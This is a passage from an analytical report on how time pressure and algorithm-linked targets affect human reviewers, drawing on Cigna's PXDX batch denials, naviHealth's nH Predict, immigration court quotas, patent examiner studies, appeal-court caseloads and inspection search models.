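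Unlike the reconstructed Cigna score, the plan included a quality check. Judges had to have fewer than 15 per cent of their cases sent back by higher tribunals. This is better than no check, but it only catches mistakes in decisions that someone appeals.

Ashley Tabaddor, president of the immigration judges' union, told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that people could question a ruling's impartiality if the judge had denied a motion out of fear for their job. Marks (2018), a former president of the same union, argued that the courts needed more judges and staff, and independence from the Justice Department.

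EOIR revoked the individual targets in October 2021 and introduced targets for whole courts in September 2025. *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures* (Owen, 2025) justified the new targets by the size of the backlog. When the person is not in detention, courts should complete 95 per cent of new cases within a year. They should also complete 95 per cent of full hearings on the first scheduled date. The new targets require accurate records but no longer include a limit on cases sent back.

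Sirce Owen, then EOIR's acting director, wrote that the agency was not reinstating individual targets "at the present time", and said that calling the 2018 measures quotas was a partisan misrepresentation. Her strongest argument is that judges completed an average of 958 cases each in fiscal year 2024 without any such target, which shows that 700 is attainable. But the average is a poor measure of whether judges had time to weigh the evidence, because it counts an order against someone who never appeared the same as a decision after a long asylum hearing.

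The one-year target covers new and reopened cases, not the existing backlog, so courts could meet it by hearing new cases first and leaving old ones to wait. The immigration lawyers' association AILA therefore overstates the point when it calls the target mathematically impossible on the grounds that pending cases had already waited 636 days on average.

Court-wide targets can still affect individual judges' workloads. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ pushes immigration judges to deny asylum in new training* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg Law report, says the metrics require judges to hear four to six cases a day, up from about three. Owen's memo gives no daily number, so any such requirement must have come from how managers applied the memo.

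The number of permanent immigration judges, excluding supervisors, fell from 683 to 520 in the year to February 2026, according to OPB's *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges than it did a year* (2026). EOIR then hired heavily and reported a whole corps of nearly 700 in May (EOIR, 2026). In October, EOIR announced that by the end of September the courts had completed a record of nearly 974,000 cases in the fiscal year and had cut the backlog by more than 678,000 since January 2025. With about 700 judges, that is nearly 1,400 completed cases each, or twice the 2018 quota, though the figure is rough because the number of judges changed so much during the year.

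Part of the increase comes from "mega" hearings, days on which one judge has more than 50 cases. Gonzalez and Mayes-Osterman (2026), in *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders*, report more than 1,300 of them in June 2026, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. Elizabeth Young, a former immigration judge, said of such days that "you're working through a list, not holding court". On one such day in Harlingen, Texas, a judge had about 90 cases, and most lasted less than five minutes.

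These hearings are usually a person's first appearance, not the full hearing of an asylum claim, so five minutes may sometimes be enough. People who don't appear face the greater danger. Courts now give many people little more than one month's notice, down from about six, and the share who miss their hearings rose from 20 per cent in January 2025 to 40 per cent in June 2026. A judge can order an absent person's deportation almost immediately, and the court then nearly always treats their asylum claim as abandoned. Monthly deportation orders rose from almost 33,000 to about 79,000 over the same period.

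The Justice Department says that judges are resolving cases faster while handling them fairly and lawfully, and that delay harms immigrants with valid claims. Delay does harm them, but they are worse off if they miss a hearing because of short notice. Andrew Arthur of the Center for Immigration Studies, who supports the faster hearings, worries that overloaded judges could burn out or deny people due process.

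### Employers that dropped speed metrics

Some employers have stopped judging staff by speed. According to Rucker and Armstrong, the pharmacy chain Walgreens removed speed measurements from its pharmacists' performance reviews in 2022, after some people alleged that the practice could lead to dangerous mistakes. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project records that when the Justice Department ended quotas for immigration judges in 2021, it said it was developing measures that would accurately reflect their workload.

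Dropping a metric removes one reason to hurry but doesn't add review capacity. If a pharmacist's prescription volume and staffing stay the same, so does the average time available for each prescription. Immigration judges averaged more completed cases in 2024, when they had no quotas, than the 678 they averaged when the department introduced quotas. The mix of cases may have changed, but the courts were also short of judges and receiving record numbers of new cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Office for Immigration Review Immigration Judge Staffing Issues* (2026).

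An organisation can also reduce the number of decisions that need review. The Cigna Group (2026) says it has stopped requiring prior authorisation for 345 tests, procedures and services, which cut the volume of medical requests by about 15 per cent. With the same number of reviewers, that would leave nearly 18 per cent more time for each remaining request. The benefit would be smaller if Cigna also reduced its staff, or if the requests it dropped were mostly quick to review.

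## Approval in seconds and targets tied to the algorithm's answer

Under Cigna's dashboard, doctors could still open a file and overrule the nurse, but doing so lowered their score. Some organisations have reportedly gone further than a tight quota, by letting reviewers approve proposals in batches or by penalising staff who depart from the software's answer.

### Denials by the batch

According to former Cigna doctors, the company used batch approval in a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The system relies on a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which Cigna will cover each one. When a clinic bills Cigna for a vitamin D test, for example, software compares the diagnosis code on the bill with the list. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the software proposes a denial, and a medical director electronically signs a whole batch of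 denials at once.

Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors saw no patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former doctor said. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, developed the system with his team at Cigna after building a similar one at UnitedHealthcare. Normally a nurse screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it. Former executives said a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying a small claim cost Cigna less than denying it.

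Batch approval changed that calculation. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went on to do so. Until then it had paid for every such test without review. It expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If an individual review costs a few hundred dollars, reviewing each of these claims would have cost more than it saved, so the refusals made financial sense only if doctors spent almost no time on them.

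### What an average of 1.2 seconds can show

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used PXDX to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica attributes both figures to company documents but does not explain how the average was calculated. Patients who sued Cigna repeat the figure in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) but cite ProPublica, so the complaint is not separate evidence.

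Such an average is usually the total time divided by the number of claims. If this one was calculated that way, 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each come to 100 hours of work, shared among all the doctors over two months. The average does not show how they divided that time among the claims. A doctor who spent two minutes on one claim in every hundred and no time on the other 99 would also average 1.2 seconds.

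The totals for individual doctors are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on anyone having timed the reviews. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly spreadsheet of the PXDX cases each had handled, and former doctors said these were all denials. One medical director handled 121,000 cases in the first two months of 2022. Even if that doctor had worked 320 hours in those months and done nothing else, each claim would have received less than ten seconds, which is too little time to read a patient's file.

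At four minutes per claim, reviewing 300,000 claims individually would have taken 20,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 60 doctors for two months. Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors, which he considered inefficient.

These numbers don't show how many of the denials were wrong. If the list was medically sound and the clinics had entered the right codes, a doctor who read the file would have reached the same decision. ProPublica's main example suggests the list could be wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test medically unnecessary.

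When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although his doctor had found the deficiency through the test itself. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. More time at the first review might not have helped him, since the second doctor still got it wrong. But Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PXDX denial, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 unexamined.

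### Cigna's defence and the lawsuits

Cigna Healthcare (2023) describes PXDX as simple software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". The company says it uses PXDX for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that PXDX denials make up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. It says the check does not stop anyone from getting care because it happens after treatment. Cigna adds that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial, since doctors in its network should not bill them, and that most claims in the system are paid automatically.

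This defence is partly fair. Wrongly refusing to pay for a finished blood test does less harm than refusing to allow an operation, and experts can check a fixed list of codes once instead of checking every claim. But the software's simplicity is irrelevant to whether a doctor examined the claim. Van Terheyden's letter gave a medical reason and carried the signature of a medical director, whose review many states require.

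Cigna also says that the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, uses a similar process. According to ProPublica, Medicare's version blocks wrongly coded claims but does not reject any on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that PXDX, as the reporter described it, raised "some red flags". The regulator wrote that medical directors would find it difficult to comply with state law if they were just rubber-stamping the software's output.

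Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told The Hospitalist that they would have difficulty winning, partly because the people the system had harmed would be hard to identify. Patients can hardly tell from a signed letter whether anyone read their file. This problem soon arose when Cigna said that the claims in the original complaint had never gone through PXDX, as InsuranceNewsNet reported in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

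Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd ruled that none of the plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support a claim for denied benefits. He let them amend that claim and allowed other parts of the case to proceed. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the two sides were sharing witness interviews with a second class action in Connecticut. Their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed that the plaintiffs apply for class certification by 29 October and that Cigna respond in January 2027. The court had already scheduled the trial for November 2027, so a ruling on whether the batch denials were lawful may be a year or more away.

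### A target set by the prediction

Staff at naviHealth, a company that manages care for insurers, had more time per patient than Cigna's doctors had per claim, but they had difficulty when they disagreed with an algorithm called nH Predict. Ross and Herman (2023) investigated the algorithm in a series for the health news outlet STAT, using internal documents and interviews with former employees.

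The algorithm predicts how many days of nursing-home care or rehabilitation a patient will need after a hospital stay. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients. NaviHealth uses it for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private, taxpayer-funded alternatives to traditional Medicare. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest insurer in that market, bought naviHealth in 2020.

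A case manager, often a trained therapist, gathers the records and runs the algorithm. As the predicted discharge date approaches, the case manager either asks for more days or recommends that payment stop. One of naviHealth's doctors makes the final decision.

In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep their patients' total days within 3 per cent of the algorithm's prediction, and in 2023 it narrowed the margin to less than 1 per cent. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together. Under the 2023 target, if the algorithm predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, their combined stays had to be less than 101 days.

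One case manager had 27 patients at the time of STAT's interview. The algorithm predicted a 17-day stay for one of that case manager's patients. If it predicted 17 days for all 27, the 1 per cent margin would allow between four and five extra days across the whole group. A nursing-home association told the Senate about a patient who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond a predicted stay of 13.2 days. To absorb those 16 days within a 1 per cent margin, a case manager would need about 94 patients with 17-day predictions. With a 3 per cent margin, the case manager would need about 31.

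Patients who leave early give case managers some room to let others stay longer. The 2023 target counted short stays even when they ended because the patient had to go back to hospital, so a relapse could help a case manager meet it. Like a limit on overrides, the margin stayed the same however often the algorithm was wrong. The prediction reflects the average stay of similar patients, so some people will need longer even if that average is exactly right.

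Former staff said they could be disciplined for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth put her on a performance plan and then fired her in 2023 for missing her goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so the target was not the only reason. Other employees said managers questioned whether staff who repeatedly sought longer stays needed retraining. Several of them found the algorithm useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

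The doctors who made the final decisions did not always correct the problem. In 2021 case managers complained in internal messages that a doctor had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth told STAT that it trains its doctors to read every document in a case and was not aware of the complaints.

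UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care, or give staff incentives to do so. It says medical directors make the decisions according to Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson said the 1 per cent target was one of several measures, and that when staff missed it, supervisors looked at the possible reasons. The company also said it did not apply the target to individual patients. But a case manager can reduce total days only by shortening somebody's stay, and the doctor who decides relies on records and a recommendation from a person with a target to meet.

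The target cannot explain every case in which an insurer stopped paying around the time the algorithm predicted. In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, another insurer stopped paying for 85-year-old Frances Walter's nursing home care on her 17th day there. The algorithm had predicted a stay of 16.6 days. She could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

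### What the Senate investigators found

*Refusal of Recovery*, published in October 2024 by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of company documents to examine three large Medicare Advantage insurers. It shows that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, refused 10.9 per cent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. For skilled nursing homes, the rate rose from 1.4 per cent in 2019 to 12.6 per cent in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed those requests. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all types of care barely changed.

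These figures cover decisions about admitting patients, whereas the 1 per cent target concerned how long they stayed. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that nH Predict did not make admission decisions. The investigators cite press coverage, including STAT's, for the claim that staff had to follow the algorithm, so their findings do not independently confirm it.

In 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a tool that pointed reviewers to relevant evidence, and it cut review time by six to ten minutes per request. Another model sorted requests into those to approve automatically and those to send to a person. It led to faster handling and more denials. According to company minutes, the extra denials came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If so, the faster reviews were more accurate in those cases, though an insurer has less financial reason to look for care it wrongly refused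 than for care it wrongly approved.

The investigators also found that CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, planned to give each reviewer more work. In January 2019 it expected requests in its Medicare Advantage division to rise by 16 per cent that year while the review team shrank from 242 people to 220, which would mean about 28 per cent more requests per person. The subcommittee's staff recommended stronger rules to keep predictive software from unduly influencing reviewers, and warned that even software that can only approve requests may put reviewers under pressure to rubber-stamp its recommendations.

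### The case against UnitedHealth

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let patients and the estates of deceased patients pursue breach-of-contract claims, according to *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* (Clough, 2025). The plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that clinicians would make coverage decisions, according to *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026). The case may therefore depend on whether the doctors exercised their own judgement or merely confirmed the prediction.

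In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' request in six of seven categories, according to Becker's in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

UnitedHealth later asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally bars courts from awarding damages that would undercut rates a regulator has approved. In their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the change on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to its *Scheduling Order* (2026). These rulings settle what the two sides may argue and which documents they must share, but not whether UnitedHealth wrongly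 denied care.

### Twenty seconds per target

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) raises the same concern in a military case. It reported that the Israeli army used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. One source told Abraham that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the target was male. That is much longer than 1.2 seconds, but on this account the officers did not use the time to check whether the man was a fighter.

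The Israeli army disputes this. It says it has no AI system that identifies terrorists, that the supposed system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Those directives don't show how long officers actually spent on each target. The British defence think tank RUSI cautions in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the army opens its systems to them.

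### Time to look and freedom to disagree

Batch approval leaves reviewers no time to check a file, and penalties for departing from the software stop them from disagreeing freely even when they do check. Suppose the housing agency let its reviewers stop support for fifty tenants at once with one button. The reviewer would never open page nine of the cleaner's file, and nobody would learn that two payroll companies had reported the same wages. If the agency instead disciplined reviewers whose decisions strayed more than 1 per cent from the software's, the reviewer might find the payslip and stop the support anyway.

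More staff could give Cigna's doctors time to open the files. It would help naviHealth's case managers less, because they often already believed that a patient needed to stay, and the company would also have to stop judging them by the algorithm's prediction. Errors are also easier to trace when reviewers have read the files. NaviHealth's staff left written complaints about the cases of patients on antibiotics, but a doctor who signs fifty denials without reading them doesn't know which ones are wrong.

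## Less time per case in patent offices and courts

Cigna's records suggest that its doctors had too little time to read the files, but they don't show how many decisions would have changed with more time. Measuring that requires comparing similar reviewers who handle similar cases with different amounts of time. The closest comparisons come from patent offices and appeal courts.

The officials in these studies were not reviewing decisions proposed by software, but their work was similar. A trained official checks a document prepared by an applicant's lawyer or a lower court, and it stands unless the official finds a reason against it. But the settings also differ greatly. A US patent examiner spends about 19 hours on an application, while the housing agency's reviewers have seven minutes. An examiner also knows that the lawyer is arguing for a client, whereas a reviewer may treat software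 as neutral. The studies are therefore better evidence of the direction in which time pressure shifts decisions than of how many errors a given cut in review time would cause.

### Promotions that cut examiners' hours

A patent examiner has to decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. US law presumes that an application meets these standards, so an examiner who cannot explain why it fails must grant the patent. Showing that an invention is obvious takes especially long because the examiner usually has to find several earlier patents or publications, known as prior art, and explain why an ordinary specialist would have found it obvious to combine them.

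The Patent Office sets the hours examiners get per application by field and pay grade. In artificial intelligence, a junior examiner at grade GS-7 got 45.1 hours and a senior one at GS-14 got 23.4. In compound tools, one of the simplest fields, they got 19.7 and 10.2. Each promotion cuts the allowance by roughly 10 to 15 per cent, and some reduction makes sense because good examiners get faster.

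The legal scholars Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used these promotions to measure the effect of less time. They matched 1.4 million applications that the office had finished with by July 2012 to about 9,000 examiners, whose grades and experience they obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a technical group, so a promoted examiner should not start receiving better inventions.

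Comparing junior examiners with senior ones would be misleading, because those who stay and win promotion may have been more generous from the start. Frakes and Wasserman instead compared each examiner with the same person's earlier record. In simplified form, their model is:

chance of a grant = examiner effect + year effect + grade effect + experience effect

The examiner effect controls for a person's lasting habits, and the year effect controls for changes across the whole office. The effect of experience is hard to separate from the year effect because every examiner gains a year of experience each year, so the study groups experience into two-year blocks. Experience can be separated from grade because examiners wait different lengths of time for promotion.

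Grant rates rose with every promotion. In the simplest version of the model, which leaves out the effect of experience, an examiner's grant rate was 19 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7. With experience included, the difference was 10.8 points. The table shows how other measures changed in the simplest version.

| Measure | Average | Change from GS-7 to GS-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 67.6% | +19.0 points |
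| Obviousness as a share of rejection types used | 45.4% | −4.4 points |
| Share of cited prior art that the examiner found | 54.5% | −4.0 points |
| Patents renewed after four years | 88.6% | −21.7 points |
| Patents renewed after eight years | 71.6% | −41.7 points |

Examiners with fewer hours seem to have searched less and raised fewer of the objections that take longest to prepare. Owners must pay to renew a patent, so low renewal rates suggest that the additional patents were worth less than average.

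The renewal figures are hard to interpret, though, because additional grants alone cannot explain so large a fall. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had GS-7 hours, the office's grant rate would be 14 points lower, or about 54 per cent. A rise of 19 points from that level means that roughly a quarter of a GS-14 examiner's patents are additional ones. Even if owners renewed none of these, the renewal rate could fall by only about 26 points, yet it fell by nearly 42 after eight years. Owners may also let a valid patent lapse because it is commercially worthless.

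### Time, experience or looser supervision

Examiners' grant rates eventually fell between promotions, which is hard to explain if examiners simply become more lenient with age or seniority. The rate jumped on promotion to GS-14 and then drifted down, and examiners who had spent nine or more years at that grade had a grant rate about 7 percentage points lower than when they reached it. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to build better rejections, until another promotion takes away some of the time they need.

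Reduced supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. The last two promotions also let examiners sign some, and then all, of their own decisions, and an examiner whose work nobody checks may put in less effort. But Frakes and Wasserman point out that grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which brought no such authority. Obviousness rejections fell the most, while rejections for lack of usefulness or unsuitable subject matter, which need no search of prior art, did not fall. An examiner who was avoiding work would have less reason to cut back specifically on the slowest objections.

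Looser supervision may still explain part of the result. In the version with the experience effect, the last two promotions account for 5.8 of the 10.8 points but less than a fifth of the reduction in hours between GS-7 and GS-14. Losing an hour may matter more when examiners have fewer left, but the additional authority that comes with these promotions could have had the same effect.

The study also doesn't directly test whether the additional patents were invalid. It assumes that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. On that assumption, giving every examiner GS-7 hours would stop the office from wrongly granting about 60,000 to 80,000 patents a year.

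### Drug patents and two extra hours

Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, measured patent validity more directly by comparing US decisions with those of the European Patent Office (EPO). Drug companies almost always apply in both places. The EPO applies similar standards and has a reputation for careful examination, so a US patent is more likely to be invalid if the EPO refused the same invention.

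The study focuses on "secondary" patents, which cover features such as a drug's dosage or the way patients take it. These patents expire later than the patent on the active ingredient and can keep cheaper generic versions off the market. Soon after an examiner was promoted, the share of their secondary patents that the European Patent Office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points.

Promotions had no such effect on patents for active ingredients, which are quicker to check because a chemical structure defines the invention clearly and makes it easier to search for. If promotion made examiners generally careless, the effect should have appeared in both kinds of patent. The effect on secondary patents was also stronger when examiners could not have seen the EPO's search report, which would have saved them work.

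In February 2010 the US patent office gave examiners at every grade two more hours per application. Afterwards, secondary patents did better on the study's measures of validity. Because the extra time did not depend on promotion, this result supports the view that time itself matters and that restoring it can help. But all examiners got the extra time at once, so other causes are harder to rule out.

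Pharmaceutical examiners are not unusually rushed by the patent office's standards. At pay grade GS-11 they had nearly 25 hours per application, and at GS-14 just under 18. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) notes that examiners get more time for patents in the Orange Book, the US drug regulator's list of patents on approved drugs, than for other patents. But companies whose Orange Book applications are rejected are more likely to contest the rejection than to narrow their claims. The time an examiner needs therefore depends partly on how strongly the applicant will resist a rejection.

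### Is closer examination worth the money?

Even if more time produces better decisions, it may cost more than it saves. Lemley (2001) argued in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* that most patents don't deserve close examination because nobody will use them against a competitor. He estimated that at most about 2 per cent lead to a lawsuit and fewer than 0.2 per cent reach trial. He concluded that courts should examine those few closely and that the patent office is right not to study the rest closely.

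Suppose closer examination costs $2,000 more per patent and two patents in a hundred lead to lawsuits. The extra examination then costs $100,000 for each patent that is litigated. Lemley put the typical cost of a lawsuit up to the end of discovery, the stage when the parties exchange evidence, at $799,000 per side, or about $1.6 million in total. The extra examination would therefore pay for itself if it prevented more than one such lawsuit in sixteen. Many suits settle earlier and cost less, so it would have to prevent a larger share of them.

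Lemley had only rough guesses for some of the numbers such a calculation needs, according to a review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship. In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman (2019) replaced some of these guesses with estimates from their own data. They calculated that doubling examination time would add $660 million a year to staff spending and reduce the grant rate by 27 per cent. The savings would total over $900 million, according to the Jotwell review. They include more than $490 million in litigation, according to the text of the review in Techrights' *Just Published* (2019), and $301 million from lower spending on pursuing applications, according to Frakes and Wasserman's slides.

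The staffing estimate assumes that an examiner costs 2.04 times their base salary, once benefits, office space and management are included. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in their *Online Appendix to Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, also tried multipliers of 1.5 and 2.5. If the whole cost scales with the multiplier, 2.5 gives a cost of about $810 million, still below the estimated savings. The result is more sensitive to the $301 million, without which the savings would be about $600 million, slightly less than the central cost estimate.

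The calculation also leaves out what invalid patents cost consumers. In their drug study, Frakes and Wasserman estimated that giving examiners 50 per cent more time for one year's secondary patent applications would bring generic versions to market a combined 16.9 years earlier, with gains to consumers far above the cost of the added hours. But lower expected profits could discourage companies from developing new drugs, and Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that this loss could change the balance.

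IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports patent attorney Gene Quinn's objection that it is irrational to expect only perfection from the patent office. He said that more than 90 per cent of patents are never litigated, commercialised or licensed. By contrast, Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges, quoted in IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004), argued that lawsuits will not reliably correct the office's mistakes, because a patent's owner often has much more at stake than a challenger.

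Lemley's reasoning applies poorly to benefits and insurance. It depends on most patents being harmless and on someone having the money and motive to challenge the others. Wrongly stopping a housing payment does harm at once, and few people appeal (Cigna's own estimate was 5 per cent). More review is also harder for a benefit agency to fund. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that the Patent Office could raise its examination fees to pay for the extra hours, but a benefit agency can hardly charge tenants for checking whether they qualify.

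### A flood of immigration appeals

The evidence from courts begins with a reform at the Board of Immigration Appeals, the part of the US Justice Department that reviews immigration judges' decisions. In February 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear the Board's backlog of some 56,000 cases quickly. The next month, the Board extended a "streamlined" procedure to all asylum and deportation appeals. It allowed a single member to uphold a decision without giving reasons. Previously, three members had been the norm.

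According to Huang's *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011), the Board doubled its output almost immediately. More of its decisions upheld deportation, and over half were summary orders with no explanation. This fits the idea that hurried reviewers leave decisions as they are, but it is weaker evidence than the patent studies. The reform changed the number of reviewers and the need to give reasons as well as the pace, and the backlog may have contained different kinds of cases.

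The Board's procedures are in dispute again. In February 2026 the government published an interim final rule on them, and in April the Center for Gender & Refugee Studies opposed it as inconsistent with US obligations under international law (*CGRS Comment on BIA Appellate Procedures IFR*, 2026).

Many people who lost at the Board in 2002 and afterwards took their cases to the federal appeal courts. About three-quarters of these cases went to two regional courts, the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California. The caseloads of these two courts rose by more than 40 per cent, while the number of judgeships stayed the same.

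Huang did not study the immigration cases themselves, since the reform had changed their quality. He looked at ordinary civil appeals, such as contract, copyright and employment disputes, which had nothing to do with immigration but competed for the same judges' time. He also excluded criminal and prisoner cases, because major legal changes had affected those. His comparison was:

effect of the surge = change in the two flooded courts − change in the other courts

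Three years into the surge, reversal rates in civil cases in both flooded courts were about 4 percentage points lower than they would have been without it. Before the surge, the Second Circuit had reversed at least part of the lower court's ruling in about 10 per cent of civil appeals, and the Ninth in about 13 per cent. Rates elsewhere stayed fairly flat. The result held when Huang left out cases involving people without lawyers, which court staff handle differently, and cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers may have been distracted by the immigration work.

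If judges reverse only wrong rulings, and the share of appealed rulings that are wrong did not change, the drop from 13 to 9 per cent means that the Ninth Circuit detected about 30 per cent fewer errors, and the Second Circuit about 40 per cent fewer.

An earlier crisis in the Second Circuit, when five of its thirteen judgeships fell vacant between 1996 and 1998, supports Huang's interpretation. Reversals dropped, then rebounded after new judges filled four of the seats. Politics is an unlikely explanation, because both the departures and the appointments increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents, yet reversals fell and then rose.

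Fewer reversals do not necessarily mean more mistakes. Huang notes that an appeal court's main advantage over a trial judge is time to reflect, so a court without that time may be wise to defer to the trial judge. Forcing overloaded judges to intervene more could introduce errors. If some of the earlier reversals were mistaken, the calculation above overstates the loss.

### A study that found no clear effect

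If heavier caseloads reduce reversals, adding judges should increase them. Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, tested this with more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeal courts between 1970 and 2024. Each additional judgeship was associated with a 0.5 percentage point rise in the reversal rate, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.31 to +1.31, so the true effect could be zero. The main results table gives a smaller estimate, about 0.3 points.

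Howell's study is too imprecise to contradict Huang. For a court that gains six judges, his interval runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of nearly 8. Only four courts added four or more judges at once. Howell's automated sorting of outcomes differed from his own reading in about 14 per cent of a test sample. New judges may also decide differently from their colleagues whatever their caseload.

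Howell also tried to reproduce Huang's results for the Second Circuit. He found the same falls in reversals in official court records, but none in the database he had used for the state courts, which contains nearly all precedential opinions but far fewer of the others. Since that database did not show the effect of a 40 per cent surge in cases, it is unlikely to show the effect of one or two more judges.

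Huang's evidence is also limited because only two courts experienced the surge. Judges have disagreed about the effect of heavy caseloads. In the 1990s, Judge Richard Posner suspected that they were making appeal courts more deferential. By 2006 he thought the courts had absorbed the growth in cases "relatively painlessly", partly by hearing less oral argument and publishing fewer opinions.

### Which way hurried decisions lean

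When officials had less time, patent decisions moved towards granting and appeal decisions towards affirming. If lack of time only made officials careless, examiners would also have wrongly rejected some inventions. The Jotwell review adds that applicants did not appeal more often against rejections by examiners with less time, although more appeals would be expected if those rejections had become less reliable.

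Under time pressure, patent examiners and judges more often make the decision that takes less work. Lemley lists several reasons why granting a patent is easier for an examiner. Only rejections need written reasons, and an applicant can keep refiling after a rejection, so only a grant is sure to close the case. Appeal judge Ruggero Aldisert warned that judges affirm some decisions because a reversal needs "a time-consuming, researched opinion". Judges can also save time by ruling that a party failed to raise a point at the right moment, which usually favours whoever won in the lower court.

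Social Security judges and Cigna's doctors described a similar pull towards the quicker decision. If other kinds of review work the same way, less time will move decisions towards the default outcome. At the housing agency, cutting the minutes per case would then lead to more wrongly stopped payments, or to more wrongly continued ones if continuing support were the default. A good test would vary both the time and the default, which neither the patent studies nor Huang's could do because the law fixed the default in each.

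Software errors also spread differently from those in patent applications and court rulings. A faulty wage database can produce the same mistake in hundreds of files, while the flaws in a weak patent application are usually particular to it. A reviewer with time to find one such database mistake can alert colleagues to the rest.

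## Reading speed and missed findings in radiology and visual inspection

Patent examiners have hours for each application, but many reviewers of automated decisions have minutes or seconds. The closest evidence on such short checks comes from studies of people who look for visible faults, such as factory inspectors, airport screeners and radiologists (doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans). Researchers can plant a known fault, change how long people have to look, and count how many find it. Most of these people examine the object or image without a software recommendation, so the studies show how time affects searching but don't measure automation bias.

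### How search time affects detection

In *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy*, the industrial engineer Colin Drury described seven studies of inspection speed, which gave similar results whatever the product. Drury wanted to find the most economical speed and use it to calculate how many inspectors a factory needs.

Drury's model gives the chance that an inspector finds a fault within t seconds:

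chance of detection = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

Here τ (tau) is the average time a person needs to find that fault. If τ is 60 seconds, an inspector has an 86 per cent chance of finding the fault in 120 seconds, a 63 per cent chance in 60 seconds and a 39 per cent chance in 30 seconds.

The formula follows from the way people search. The eye rests on one spot for about a third of a second, takes in a small area and jumps to another spot. If each glance has a 1 in 180 chance of landing on the fault, and the inspector doesn't keep track of where they have already looked, finding the fault takes 180 glances on average, or 60 seconds. The chance of still missing it after n glances is (179/180)ⁿ, which is almost exactly exp(−n/180).

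An inspector who never looked at the same spot twice would cover the whole item in those 180 glances and do better at every speed:

| Time spent | Random search | Perfectly systematic search |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 39% | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 100% |
| 120 seconds | 86% | 100% |

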